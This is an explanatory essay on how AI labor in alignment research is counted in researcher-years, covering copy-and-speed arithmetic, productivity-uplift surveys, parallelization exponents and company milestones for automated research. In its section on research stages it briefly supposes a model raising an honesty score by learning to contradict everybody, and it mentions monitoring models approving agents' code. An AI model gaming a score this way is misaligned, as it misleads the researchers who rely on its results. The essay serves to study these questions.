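# How much human research one automated researcher is worth: counting AI labor in alignment work

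## Why AI labor is counted in researcher-years

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue intended goals and on checking that they do. Some alignment researchers expect AI systems to take over most of this work, and they tend to describe how much AI could contribute as a number of human researchers working for a number of years. Jan Leike gave a much-quoted example in an interview of July 27, 2023, when he was co-leading OpenAI's Superalignment team. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher (an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human direction) and run it at scale. Leike told Daniel Filan (2023), in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that if AI progress became very fast, a good way to keep up would be to have such automated researchers do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week".

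People still make claims of this kind. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that if AI did most of AI development while humans set the direction, companies of 100 people could do the work of organizations of 10,000 or 100,000.

AI labor is counted in researcher-years partly because research managers already budget in heads and years, and partly because there is no good unit for research output. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and Leike told Filan that experts disagree a good deal about which directions are even promising. Without an agreed measure of progress, people count labor instead. A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI labor said to produce as much as one human researcher of a stated quality in the same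 time, and a researcher-year is one researcher-equivalent kept up for a year. The unit measures the labor that goes into research, although the plans built on it depend on the results.

### The case for automating alignment research

Much of today's alignment research looks like ordinary experimental science. For example, researchers train a model in a new way and test whether it lies less, or trace the computations inside a neural network to find out how it reached an answer (interpretability). Other parts are closer to philosophy, where researchers rely almost entirely on careful thinking.

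The argument for handing this work to AI is that humans may be too slow to do it in time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that working out how to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safely might take a huge amount of difficult work, and that it might have to happen fast. He worries most that AI labor will greatly speed up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on humans, who are slow and scarce. Leike had a more specific reason to expect a lot of work. The main method of the time trained models on human ratings of their answers, and he thought it would stop working once raters could no longer follow what the models were doing. It would need a quite different replacement, which nobody had yet found. Hiring more people to look for one was slow, whereas adding AI researchers would only take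 more chips.

One worry is that the same AI labor would also speed up work on making AI more capable. Leike replied to Filan that far more people do that work than work on alignment, so if both groups benefit equally, the smaller one gains more. This holds if both groups get a similar amount of AI labor, but not if each group's labor grows by the same factor, because the ratio between them then stays the same.

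Filan also objected that an AI able to do this research has to be creative, plan toward goals and think well about how AIs go wrong, which already sounds like a dangerous AI. He asked what would be left for it to solve if humans could make it safe. Leike replied that much of the value would come from small, well-defined tasks that need no long-run goals, and that the system only has to be useful and trustworthy enough to hand work to. Carlsmith argues that building a safe AI researcher at the level of top human experts (an "alignment MVP", a term he adapts from Leike) is at least no harder than building a safe superintelligence, since anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the researcher. That seems right, but the plan only works if building the researcher is a good deal easier. Carlsmith thinks it is, though he grants that one could dispute this.

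This matters little if the alignment problem turns out to be easy, or if humans have decades to work on it. Carlsmith considers both possibilities, along with a long global pause, and thinks it unwise to rely on any of them. Slowing frontier development could also help alignment research keep up, and Anthropic has said it wants the world to have that option. Two months after saying so, it gave the same concern about keeping pace as its reason for automating safety research.

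Either way, the argument depends on how much research gets done. If safety needs a thousand researcher-years before some date and gets fifty, the plan has failed, however impressive each automated researcher looked. So it matters how people estimate researcher-years.

### Copies × speed × hours

The usual calculation multiplies three things:

> researcher-years per week = copies × task speed × hours worked per week ÷ 2,000

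Here task speed is how many times as fast as a human each copy finishes a task, and 2,000 is the number of hours in a human working year. Copies normally run all 168 hours of the week, so a single copy working at human speed does about 4.4 researcher-years of work in a calendar year.

The low end of Leike's remark, one thousand years of work in a week, would require about 12,000 copies at human speed, or about 400 copies at thirty times human speed. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, a 2023 post that took up the remark, instead calculated a 52,000-fold speedup, because a thousand years contain 52,000 weeks. The two answers agree once the AI's longer working hours, which the post leaves out, are counted. Dividing 52,000 by 4.4 to adjust for those hours gives about 12,000 copies.

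Much larger totals appear in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025. In its March 2027 chapter, a fictional leading company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model named Agent-3, which amount to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that the second number is smaller because each working coder uses about four copies of the model on average, some of which may be smaller models that handle subtasks.

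Put those figures into the formula:

> 50,000 × 30 × 168 ÷ 2,000 = 126,000 worker-years per week

Over a year that comes to more than 6.5 million. These figures are inputs to a fictional scenario, and nobody has measured them. The scenario gives 2027 as the single most likely year, with medians somewhat later. But people apply the same multiplication to real systems, and the example is detailed enough to show which numbers are uncertain.

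The figure of 30 is ambiguous. In the footnote it is a thinking speed, but *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement on how fast AI research might accelerate, defines it as tasks taking 30 times less time and adds that the AI need not write or think 30 times faster. The two can differ, because an agent that thinks very fast but keeps pursuing dead ends may finish no sooner than a slower one. "Less time" could also mean either working time or calendar time. Suppose a job takes a human one 40-hour working week. If the AI needs a thirtieth of those 40 hours, its ability to work nights and weekends is a separate advantage, and the total is 126,000. If it needs a thirtieth of the calendar week, the 30 already includes nights and weekends, so multiplying by the extra hours would count them twice, and the total is about 29,000.

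The number of copies is also partly a choice. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* calculates what a company could run on 1,000 of the specialized chips it might have in 2027. The chips can run some 440,000 copies if filled to the limit of their memory, with each copy producing 45 tokens (word fragments) a second. They can instead run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second if set up for speed, with each instance of the model spread over ten chips. The fast setup makes each copy 30 times quicker but cuts the combined output to about a fifteenth. The forecast settles on a setup between these two, with an average of around 300,000 copies at roughly 20 times human thinking speed, while the AI 2027 scenario has 200,000 at 30 times. The product is six million in both cases. A headline number of "AI researchers" is therefore hard to interpret without their speed.

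Few of these workers would be doing alignment. In AI 2027, the company devotes 97 percent of its internal computing work to making AI more capable and 3 percent to alignment. If the agents are divided the same way, 3 percent of the 126,000 years of work done each week is about 3,800 years of alignment work, which is consistent with Leike's "thousands".

### What the workers would be doing

A research project has several stages. Suppose, for example, that a team suspects a chatbot agrees with users whenever they state a mistaken belief.

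- **Choosing the question.** Someone decides that this failure deserves the next two months more than a dozen others do.
- **Designing.** The team picks a change to the training that might help, and a comparison that would show whether it did.
- **Coding.** Someone writes the programs that build the data, train the model and score it.
- **Running.** The programs run on the machines, and someone watches for crashes.
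- **Interpreting.** The score went up. Did the model become more honest, or did it just learn to contradict everybody?
- **Checking.** A person or program outside the project tests whether the code does what the write-up describes, and whether the result holds on questions that played no part in the training.

Real projects go through the steps in this list more than once. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe research as big loops made of smaller loops, down to the programmer who drafts a feature, runs it and tries again.

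Existing automated systems cover different parts of the list. Clune (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, presents The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyzes the data, and writes and reviews the paper. The agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the technical report behind Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, start later, after humans have picked the alignment failure and the tests that define success. Each agent reads the literature, proposes a training method and writes it up before seeing any result. Once a monitoring model has approved the code, the agent trains a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scores it. The agent then shares the score with the other agents and starts over. Chen and colleagues chose this kind of work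 partly because it is still limited by human researcher time, since people have to repeat this slow process themselves.

Writers often group the stages of research into two categories, but they draw the line in different places. Kokotajlo and Lifland separate experiment selection from experiment implementation, and they put interpreting results under selection. Anthropic separates research from engineering and likewise counts interpretation as research. Leike, talking to Filan, grouped "looking at the results" with implementing and running experiments, the work he expected AI to get good at first. So two people can both say that AI will soon handle implementation, yet disagree about whether it will be able to interpret the results.

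All of these stages take human or AI labor, and running experiments also takes computing power. For human teams the two inputs are easy to tell apart, since one shows up as salaries and the other as machines. AI workers run on the same stock of chips that experiments need, so a chip that is running a researcher is not running an experiment. In AI 2027, the company gives 6 percent of its computing power to AI researchers in early 2027 and 14 percent to experiments. By the end of the year experiments get 35 percent and the researchers still get 6, because adding more researchers would leave the company with plenty of labor and too few machines to test its ideas on. Anthropic says that writing code and running experiments now take its staff almost no time but still use computing power. A total in researcher-years counts the labor but not the chips used for experiments.

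### What the multiplication takes for granted

Reading 126,000 as that many years of human research assumes that each AI worker matches a particular human. In the March 2027 chapter of *AI 2027*, that human is the best coder. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the same 50,000 agents at the same 30-fold speed also appear at a later milestone, where the human is the best AI researcher. The total is the same for two very different workforces. Leike's phrase, "roughly human-level", could mean the level of a new hire or of the head of the lab. He also expected the system to be vastly better than people at some tasks and significantly worse at others, and it is not obvious that any human has that profile.

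Counting AI labor in researcher-years also assumes that the fifty-thousandth worker contributes as much as the first, and that thirty workers are worth the same as one worker who is thirty times faster. Human teams don't work this way, and 50,000 copies of one model may all miss the same thing. Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't assume this either. In AI 2027, the whole workforce speeds up the company's algorithmic progress only fourfold.

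Finally, the total counts as research only if the workers do the whole job, from choosing the question to checking the answer. Leike told Filan that AI would take over one type of task at a time across the whole team, while the humans concentrated on whatever was left, rather than replace employees one by one. The 50,000 workers in AI 2027 are coders, and OpenBrain keeps its human engineers to manage them because skill at deciding what to study has proved hard to train. The 126,000 are therefore strictly coder-years, and how much research they amount to depends on what the humans ask the coders to build.

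## Faster staff, more staff, time saved and share of work done

AI mostly contributes to research today by working inside human teams, so companies usually publish multipliers on their existing staff rather than headcounts. The best-known multiplier comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's own account of a model's abilities and risks). Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them, and the average answer was around 4 times.

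Ryan Greenblatt, who works at an AI safety organization, distinguished four meanings of "productivity uplift" in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and said that the choice between them matters a great deal. A fourfold uplift doesn't necessarily mean that every researcher who has the model now counts as four.

### Four measures of one team

In a hypothetical team of ten alignment researchers, each person spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on everything else, such as reading, planning and writing up. An AI then makes the coding five times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest. The researchers still split their weeks evenly, so they produce five times as much code and the same amount of everything else. This example assumes that the value of a week's work is the square root of (code × everything else), a simple way to express that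 code and good plans are each worth little without the other.

| Measure | Question | This team |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | How many times faster would everyone have to work, without AI, to match what they now achieve with it? | 2.2 |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times larger would the staff have to be, without AI, to match it? | 5 |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI? | 3 |
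| Fraction of work done by AI | What share of the work did AI do? | 67 or 95 percent |

Each researcher worked 40 hours last week, 20 of them on coding. Without AI, the coding would have taken 100 hours and the whole week's work 120, or 3 times as long. The value of the week's work rose by less than that, because five times the code with the same amount of everything else multiplies value by √5, or about 2.2. A team without AI would have to work 2.2 times as fast at everything to match this, so the serial labor acceleration is 2.2. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, worked through the same figures for an engineer who divides the day between documents and code.

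The fraction of work done by AI depends on how one counts. The humans put in 40 of the 120 hours' worth of work, so the AI did two-thirds. If the AI also typed 95 percent of the lines of code, someone could just as truthfully say it did 95 percent. Neither figure converts easily into a speedup. Greenblatt notes that people may spend much of their time learning enough about a task to instruct the AI, and it's unclear whose work that is. He adds that AI doing 90 percent of the work can be far less useful than a tenfold serial acceleration.

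For the serial measure, Greenblatt imagines all staff working faster at every activity, including meetings and thinking, with no AI or only the AI of 2020. For the parallel measure, he imagines extra staff with the same range of skills and knowledge of the company as the current staff. Both comparisons hold the quality of the staff fixed, so if an AI gave the team better ideas, the gain would have to be counted as extra speed or extra staff.

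The serial measure can go wrong when AI does something that the staff would never have done. Greenblatt had proposed an earlier version of it in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, and a reader objected that companies train their newest models partly on data that other AIs generate or grade. A staff working at double speed might not have been able to build those models without that data, in which case fairly weak AIs had already more than doubled the labor of AI research, which isn't what the measure was meant to capture. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would do or typically do, and granted that this made the definition less precise. The reader then raised the opposite problem, that an AI could be mediocre at human tasks, and so score low, yet speed up progress enormously by mass-producing training environments. Alignment research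 also includes work of this kind, such as generating thousands of test conversations that no human team would write by hand.

### Many workers against one fast worker

The team's parallel figure, 5, is larger than its serial figure because adding people helps less than speeding people up. Colleagues duplicate each other's work, spend time keeping each other informed, and wait for results before they can start the next step. A common way to model this is

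> speedup equivalent to N workers = N^λ

where λ, the parallel exponent, is below 1. With λ = 0.5, a thousand workers are worth one worker of the same skill who is about 32 times as fast. With λ = 0.4 the figure drops to about 16. The same formula converts between the two accelerations:

> parallel labor acceleration = (serial labor acceleration)^(1/λ)

The example team's 2.2 becomes 5 at λ = 0.5, and about 7.5 at λ = 0.4.

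Nobody knows the exponent precisely. Tom Davidson, who models how AI might speed up its own development, told Greenblatt in an online exchange that his median was about 0.4. He said there was very little evidence, and he thought the economist Tamay Besiroglu saw some support for values as low as 0.2. Greenblatt found these values hard to believe when comparing one researcher with a thousand. With λ = 0.2, a thousand average researchers at OpenAI would be worth one average researcher working 4 times as fast, which he called crazy. He thought even the 16 times implied by 0.4 was implausible. He found 0.4 easier to believe for smaller changes, such as going from 100 researchers to 1,000, where it implies that the 1,000 are worth 100 working 2.5 times as fast. His own median for changes of that size was about 0.55.

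λ may not be a constant, and a value that fits a tenfold change in staff may fail for a thousandfold one. Greenblatt also came to suspect that he and Davidson were discussing different quantities, because Davidson's exponent might already include the shortage of computing power for experiments. Anyone who takes a low λ from one model and uses it in another that has a separate term for computing power would count that shortage twice.

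The exponent matters a lot for totals in researcher-years. Leike's thousand years of work per week could come from 12,000 copies at human speed or 400 copies at thirty times human speed. With λ = 0.5, the 12,000 copies are worth one researcher working 110 times as fast, and the 400 copies are worth one working 600 times as fast. The second workforce can therefore do more than five times as much as the first, even though both supply the same total.

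### Value and speed

People who use AI also change what they work on, which is why time saved overstates the gain on the example team. METR separates the tasks people would do without AI (old tasks) from the tasks they choose once they have it (new tasks). METR's mathematical supplement gives a formula for each:

> uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI ÷ time they take with AI

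> uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI ÷ time they take with AI

The example team's old 40-hour week of work would now take 24 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.7. The uplift on new tasks is 3, the same as Greenblatt's current work acceleration. The gain in value, 2.2, lies between them. METR shows that this ordering holds whenever people divide their time to get the most value and judge correctly where AI helps. Uplift on old tasks understates the gain in value because it ignores the benefit of shifting effort toward tasks that AI has sped up, while uplift on new tasks overstates it because some of those tasks weren't worth the time they would have taken without AI. METR calls a task that people take on only because AI has made it faster a "Cadillac task".

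The gap can be very large. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the other 36 hours are unchanged, the speedup for the whole week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, although the website may contribute very little to the research.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported a speedup of 3 times. METR also asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. It had expected speed to come out higher, because of tasks like the website, and was surprised that the gap wasn't wider. Speed can in principle also understate value, when AI makes it possible to do something important that was out of reach before, but METR expects this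 to be the weaker effect.

Two of the value questions come close to Greenblatt's serial and parallel measures. In one, METR asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In the other, it asked how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. METR expected larger answers about copies, since copies have to coordinate. With λ = 0.5, someone who answers two months should answer four copies. The answers showed no clear difference of this kind. Respondents apparently don't distinguish speed from headcount, so survey figures are hard to interpret as a measure of one or the other.

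There is also reason to doubt the size of the reported gains. In an experiment in early 2025, METR let open-source developers use AI on some tasks and not on others. The developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and they overestimated its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. In the 2026 survey, METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed gains of 10 times or more on at least two value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may lean toward those with strong views on AI.

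Experiments can no longer easily settle the matter, because people don't want to give up their AI tools. METR (2026) reported in February that 30 to 50 percent of the developers in its newer trial had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to join, although METR paid $50 an hour. The trial therefore misses the people and tasks that AI probably helps most, so its results are likely too low.

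### Anthropic's 4 times and Greenblatt's 1.55

The system card for Mythos Preview reports that Anthropic's staff compared the model with "zero AI assistance", but it omits the question they were asked. Two months later, Anthropic gave a fuller account of the poll, which it ran in March 2026 with 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced around 4 times as much output as they would without any AI model, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless".

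Read literally, that last condition rules out many Cadillac tasks and brings the question closer to uplift on old tasks. On that reading, METR's ordering implies the gain in value was at least 4 times. But METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do with AI, which would make 4 an upper limit. Anthropic accepts that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording, and expects the true figure in March was somewhat lower.

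Greenblatt's best guess for Anthropic's serial labor acceleration is about 1.55 times, or about 1.75 times for research engineering alone. He has low confidence in both figures, and believes that well-informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the question would put the acceleration closer to 1.5 than to 4.

The difference in definitions can explain part of this gap but probably not all of it. On the example team, coding would have to become seven times as fast for the current work acceleration to reach 4. The serial labor acceleration would then be √7, or about 2.6. For it to be only 1.55, either the respondents must have overestimated how much time they saved, or the additional code must have been worth less than the square-root rule assumes. The survey evidence makes both plausible.

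The disagreement is large when measured in researcher-equivalents. If an organization has 100 alignment researchers and λ is 0.5, a serial acceleration of 1.55 is worth 140 additional researchers, while one of 4 is worth 1,500.

Greenblatt's other argument against reading the 4 as a serial acceleration concerns what would follow from it. He estimates the effect of faster staff on the pace of AI research with

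> pace of algorithmic progress = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

In Greenblatt's model, a serial acceleration of 4 makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast if computing power is unchanged. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling it would take a serial acceleration of about 5.3. Anthropic wrote in the system card that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or around 40. Greenblatt is uncertain about his exponents, but even with 0.3 instead of 0.55, the low end of what he finds plausible, a serial acceleration of about 21 would be enough. So either Anthropic uses a much more pessimistic model of how labor turns into progress, or the uplift of 4 it observed is not a serial acceleration.

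If it were, he would also change his forecasts, moving his median for the arrival of an automated coder (an AI able to do all of an AI company's coding work) from four years away to about 1.3. He complains that Anthropic published a number with such large implications but gave so little detail about how it got it. METR had made a similar complaint about an earlier Anthropic survey on the use of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the survey was weak evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

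Later estimates mostly fall between the two figures. Anthropic gave no new survey result in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, but wrote that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" and well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa (2026) estimated in July that the serial acceleration at Anthropic was probably above 2 and perhaps 2.5. He inferred this from the company's eightfold rise in merged code, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding. Others at METR, where he works, disagree, and he notes that the figure could be below 2 if much of the new code is padded or barely useful. Kokotajlo has used 2 as his median for coding alone and cited Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labor as a whole.

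None of these people had a direct measurement of serial acceleration, but a value between 1.5 and 2.5 fits the evidence better than 4 because it allows for Cadillac tasks and the tendency to overestimate time saved.

### Counting in money

Economists had to add up researchers of unequal quality long before AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) calculated an "effective number of researchers" by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. If that wage is $300,000, a firm that spends $30 million a year has 100 effective researchers, whether it employs 100 people at that wage or 20 people who earn five times as much and count as five researchers each. The method uses pay as a measure of quality, which works to the extent that employers pay people in proportion to what they contribute.

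Counting researchers by spending works badly for AI. A company that spent $30 million on running AI researchers would gain 100 effective researchers by this count, whatever the AI produced. If the price of running the AI then halved, the count would fall to 50 even though the work stayed the same.

In July 2026, METR proposed measuring an AI agent's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the agent and a human would make equal progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

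METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated the cost of human progress by interviewing two prolific contributors and having a language model estimate the work behind each entry. Each 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of labor, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then ran agents built on six models, with budgets of up to $10,000 per run for the model and its experiments. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress and had a horizon of zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest.

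At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work, but Opus 4.8 is not worth 22 hours for every $3,300 spent on it. Its whole run produced an improvement of about 1.5 percent, while $10,000 of human labor would have produced about 4 percent. According to METR, an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon uses them up, so running it twice doesn't double the gain. An agent can therefore be worth more than one researcher on a small job and much less than one on a large job, and no single researcher-equivalent describes both. METR's setup may explain some of the shortfall, since experiments took up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs and METR thinks the agents ran them wastefully.

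The results depend heavily on which human the agent is compared with. If a 1 percent speedup costs $1,000 of human labor, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's price combines a junior AI researcher's salary, $150 an hour, with an estimate of 16 hours informed by interviews with two of the contest's most productive people. Ten of the contest's 38 contributors account for 90 percent of the total speedup. A typical junior researcher would presumably need longer for each percent, which would make the agents look better.

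The measure reflects quality less on the AI's side, because it counts every real reduction in training time equally. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and about 50 percent of GPT-5.5's was fit to merge into the shared code. He liked a few of the agents' ideas but described most of their changes as "fiddling with knobs", which would be less useful for training other models.

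## Interns, median engineers and top researchers as yardsticks

Published milestones for automated research use very different human yardsticks. OpenAI has compared AI with an intern, Anthropic compares it with its whole research staff, and forecasters mostly compare it with the best person at some job. The same AI can therefore pass one milestone and fall far short of another.

### Definitions from forecasters

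The main early milestone in AI 2027 is the superhuman coder, which Kokotajlo and Lifland define as an AI that does the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using 5 percent of its computing budget. The agents must be varied enough to match other top coders with different specialties. Coding includes implementing experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which ones matter. The superhuman AI researcher meets the same conditions on speed, number and variety, but does the job of the best human AI researcher.

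In a later model, AI Futures (2025), the group behind AI 2027, used the automated coder instead, which can replace a project's entire coding staff. The earlier standard, matching the top coder, requires every agent to be that good, but a company might replace its coding staff with many weaker agents if quantity can make up for quality. The later model's superhuman AI researcher can fully automate AI research and matches the top human researcher in research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

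Greenblatt's "top-human-expert-dominating AI" has to do much more. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines it as AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task a person could do remotely, at least twice as fast and within a factor of five on cost. The experts may only use AI systems that were available by January 2023. Otherwise an expert could hand every task to the new AI, which would then be compared with itself. Greenblatt later wished he had listed full automation of AI research as a separate level. He thinks that level is probably easier to reach, since an AI could automate the research and still be worse than humans at something like vision.

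Only one of these definitions, Carlsmith's "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), is specifically about alignment. He describes it as AI labor that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. The definition doesn't set a speed or a price, and it allows humans to keep supervising the work and checking its quality. Carlsmith treats the point at which they stop as a separate milestone.

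### The two company standards

According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted in autumn 2025 that the company would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI that could do more advanced research by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had met the first goal by its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

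This definition describes a type of task and measures its length by how long a skilled researcher would take, so it doesn't compare the AI with an intern, despite the name. A human intern might need weeks for the same task, but might also be able to suggest a better one.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. This figure counts any eight hours of agent running time as a workday, whatever the agent produced, so it doesn't mean that each employee has gained three interns. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. OpenAI is still working toward an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but it doesn't specify in the announcement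 how good a human researcher the system has to match.

Anthropic's standard is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In March 2025, Anthropic made "the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work" a threshold of its own. The policy no longer includes it. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, the threshold for automated AI research has two tests, and passing either is enough:

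- **Substitution.** Anthropic's models could fully substitute for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
- **Acceleration.** AI progress has doubled or is expected to double, so that one year brings as much as two would have, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The comparison is with both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic has seen without significant AI help. The trend must also look likely to lead to further acceleration.

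The acceleration test doesn't compare AI with a human researcher, so AI could cross the threshold without being as good as anyone on the staff.

Anthropic's models don't appear to pass the substitution test. In its September 1 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". METR (2026) then evaluated the newer Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

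There is more doubt about acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reported a related METR finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This differs slightly from the doubling in the policy, because Anthropic's staff were already using AI then. Outsiders can't easily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

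Anthropic reported in its system card that its model was well below its researchers. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. The companies were describing different models, but both statements could be true of the same model.

### The case for comparing AI with ordinary staff

One could argue for using a median researcher or engineer as the yardstick on three grounds. Most research hours go into engineering, which ordinary staff can do. Companies can measure the work of ordinary staff more easily than that of top researchers, who are few and unusual. Ordinary staff also produce most of the existing output, so an AI that matches them could do most of what a research organization does now.

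Engineering may well take up most of the hours, but something else could still limit progress. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks. A yardstick based on how people spent their time before AI becomes less relevant as AI takes over the engineering. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but they expect algorithmic progress to become only 5 times as fast, partly because people would still have to wait for experiments and discuss what to try next.

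Measuring a median is also hard because it depends on how people are ranked. OpenAI reports that its median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day, but it ranked researchers by their use of agents and counted everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Finding the median in research ability would require ranking the staff by the quality of their research, and nobody has a good unit for that.

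It is easier to time ordinary staff on fixed tasks and give the same tasks to an AI. This works for well-specified engineering, but the tasks can become too easy for the AI. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so.

Ordinary staff's share of a company's research output depends on whether one counts volume or value. They probably write most of the code and run most of the experiments. But in the NanoGPT speedrun, about a quarter of the contributors made nearly all of the progress. Contributions within a company are probably less unequal, since a public contest attracts casual entrants. Even so, ordinary employees usually work on projects that someone else has chosen, so their output reflects that person's judgment as well as their own. An AI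 that replaced only these employees would still need someone to choose its projects.

The median engineer is therefore a reasonable yardstick for extra labor in a team that already has good leaders and more well-defined work than it can do, but a poor one for deciding whether AI could replace the team.

### The case for comparing AI with the best researchers

The opposite argument is that progress depends on a few people's choices about what to study, especially in alignment, which has few well-defined problems that a leader could hand to average researchers. If so, an AI at the level of an average researcher would add little, however many copies a company ran.

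The claim about choices has some support. OpenAI leaves decisions about priorities to people, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect elite human scientists to manage large teams of superhuman coders. But in both cases AI is useful before it matches the best researchers, because those researchers direct it. AI has to match them once there are too few of them to direct all the agents, or if the plan is to do without them.

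It is also hard to know who the best researchers are. Someone who bet on a successful research direction may have had unusually good judgment or been lucky. The problem is worse in alignment, because experts who disagree about which directions are promising would presumably also disagree about whose choices an AI should match.

Much of alignment is ordinary experimental science, so the claim that the field lacks settled problems is too strong. Chen and colleagues built agents that worked on alignment failures for which humans had already chosen the tests. An average researcher could have worked on those failures too. Carlsmith expects AI that does experimental work to also help with the more philosophical part of the field, for example by testing ways to oversee AI researchers.

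Someone still has to turn a vague worry into a problem with a test, and the argument for a top-researcher yardstick is much stronger for this work. If nobody chooses a good test, a thousand competent workers may improve a score that has little to do with safety. But the yardstick is also hardest to apply to this kind of work. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few experts who can provide feedback. When an AI proposes a new way of thinking about a problem, these experts may not be able to tell whether it is as good as one from a top researcher.

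A claim that AI can take over alignment research should still compare the AI with the best researchers. Otherwise, an AI that is worse at choosing research problems could replace the people who choose them now.

### Whose median, and best at what

"Median researcher" can mean the median of one company or of a whole field. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and one company employs 100 of them, spread evenly among the top 200. The company's median researcher then ranks about 100th in the field, while the field's median ranks about 500th. An AI that matches the field's median could correctly be called "as good as the median researcher", even though it is worse than every researcher at the company.

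Using the field's median researcher instead of a company's can also change how good an AI must be to meet a definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a further milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, using the gap between a company's median and top researchers. They measure the gap in doublings of skill, then set the AI twice that far above the top researcher. If the top researcher is worth 4 median colleagues, the gap is two doublings, and the AI must be four doublings above the top researcher, or 16 times as good. If the same person is worth 16 of the field's median researchers, a definition based on the field's median would make the gap four doublings, and the AI would have to be eight doublings above the top researcher, or 256 times as good. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a single company for this milestone, but for artificial superintelligence they compare the best human with the median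 professional across the whole field.

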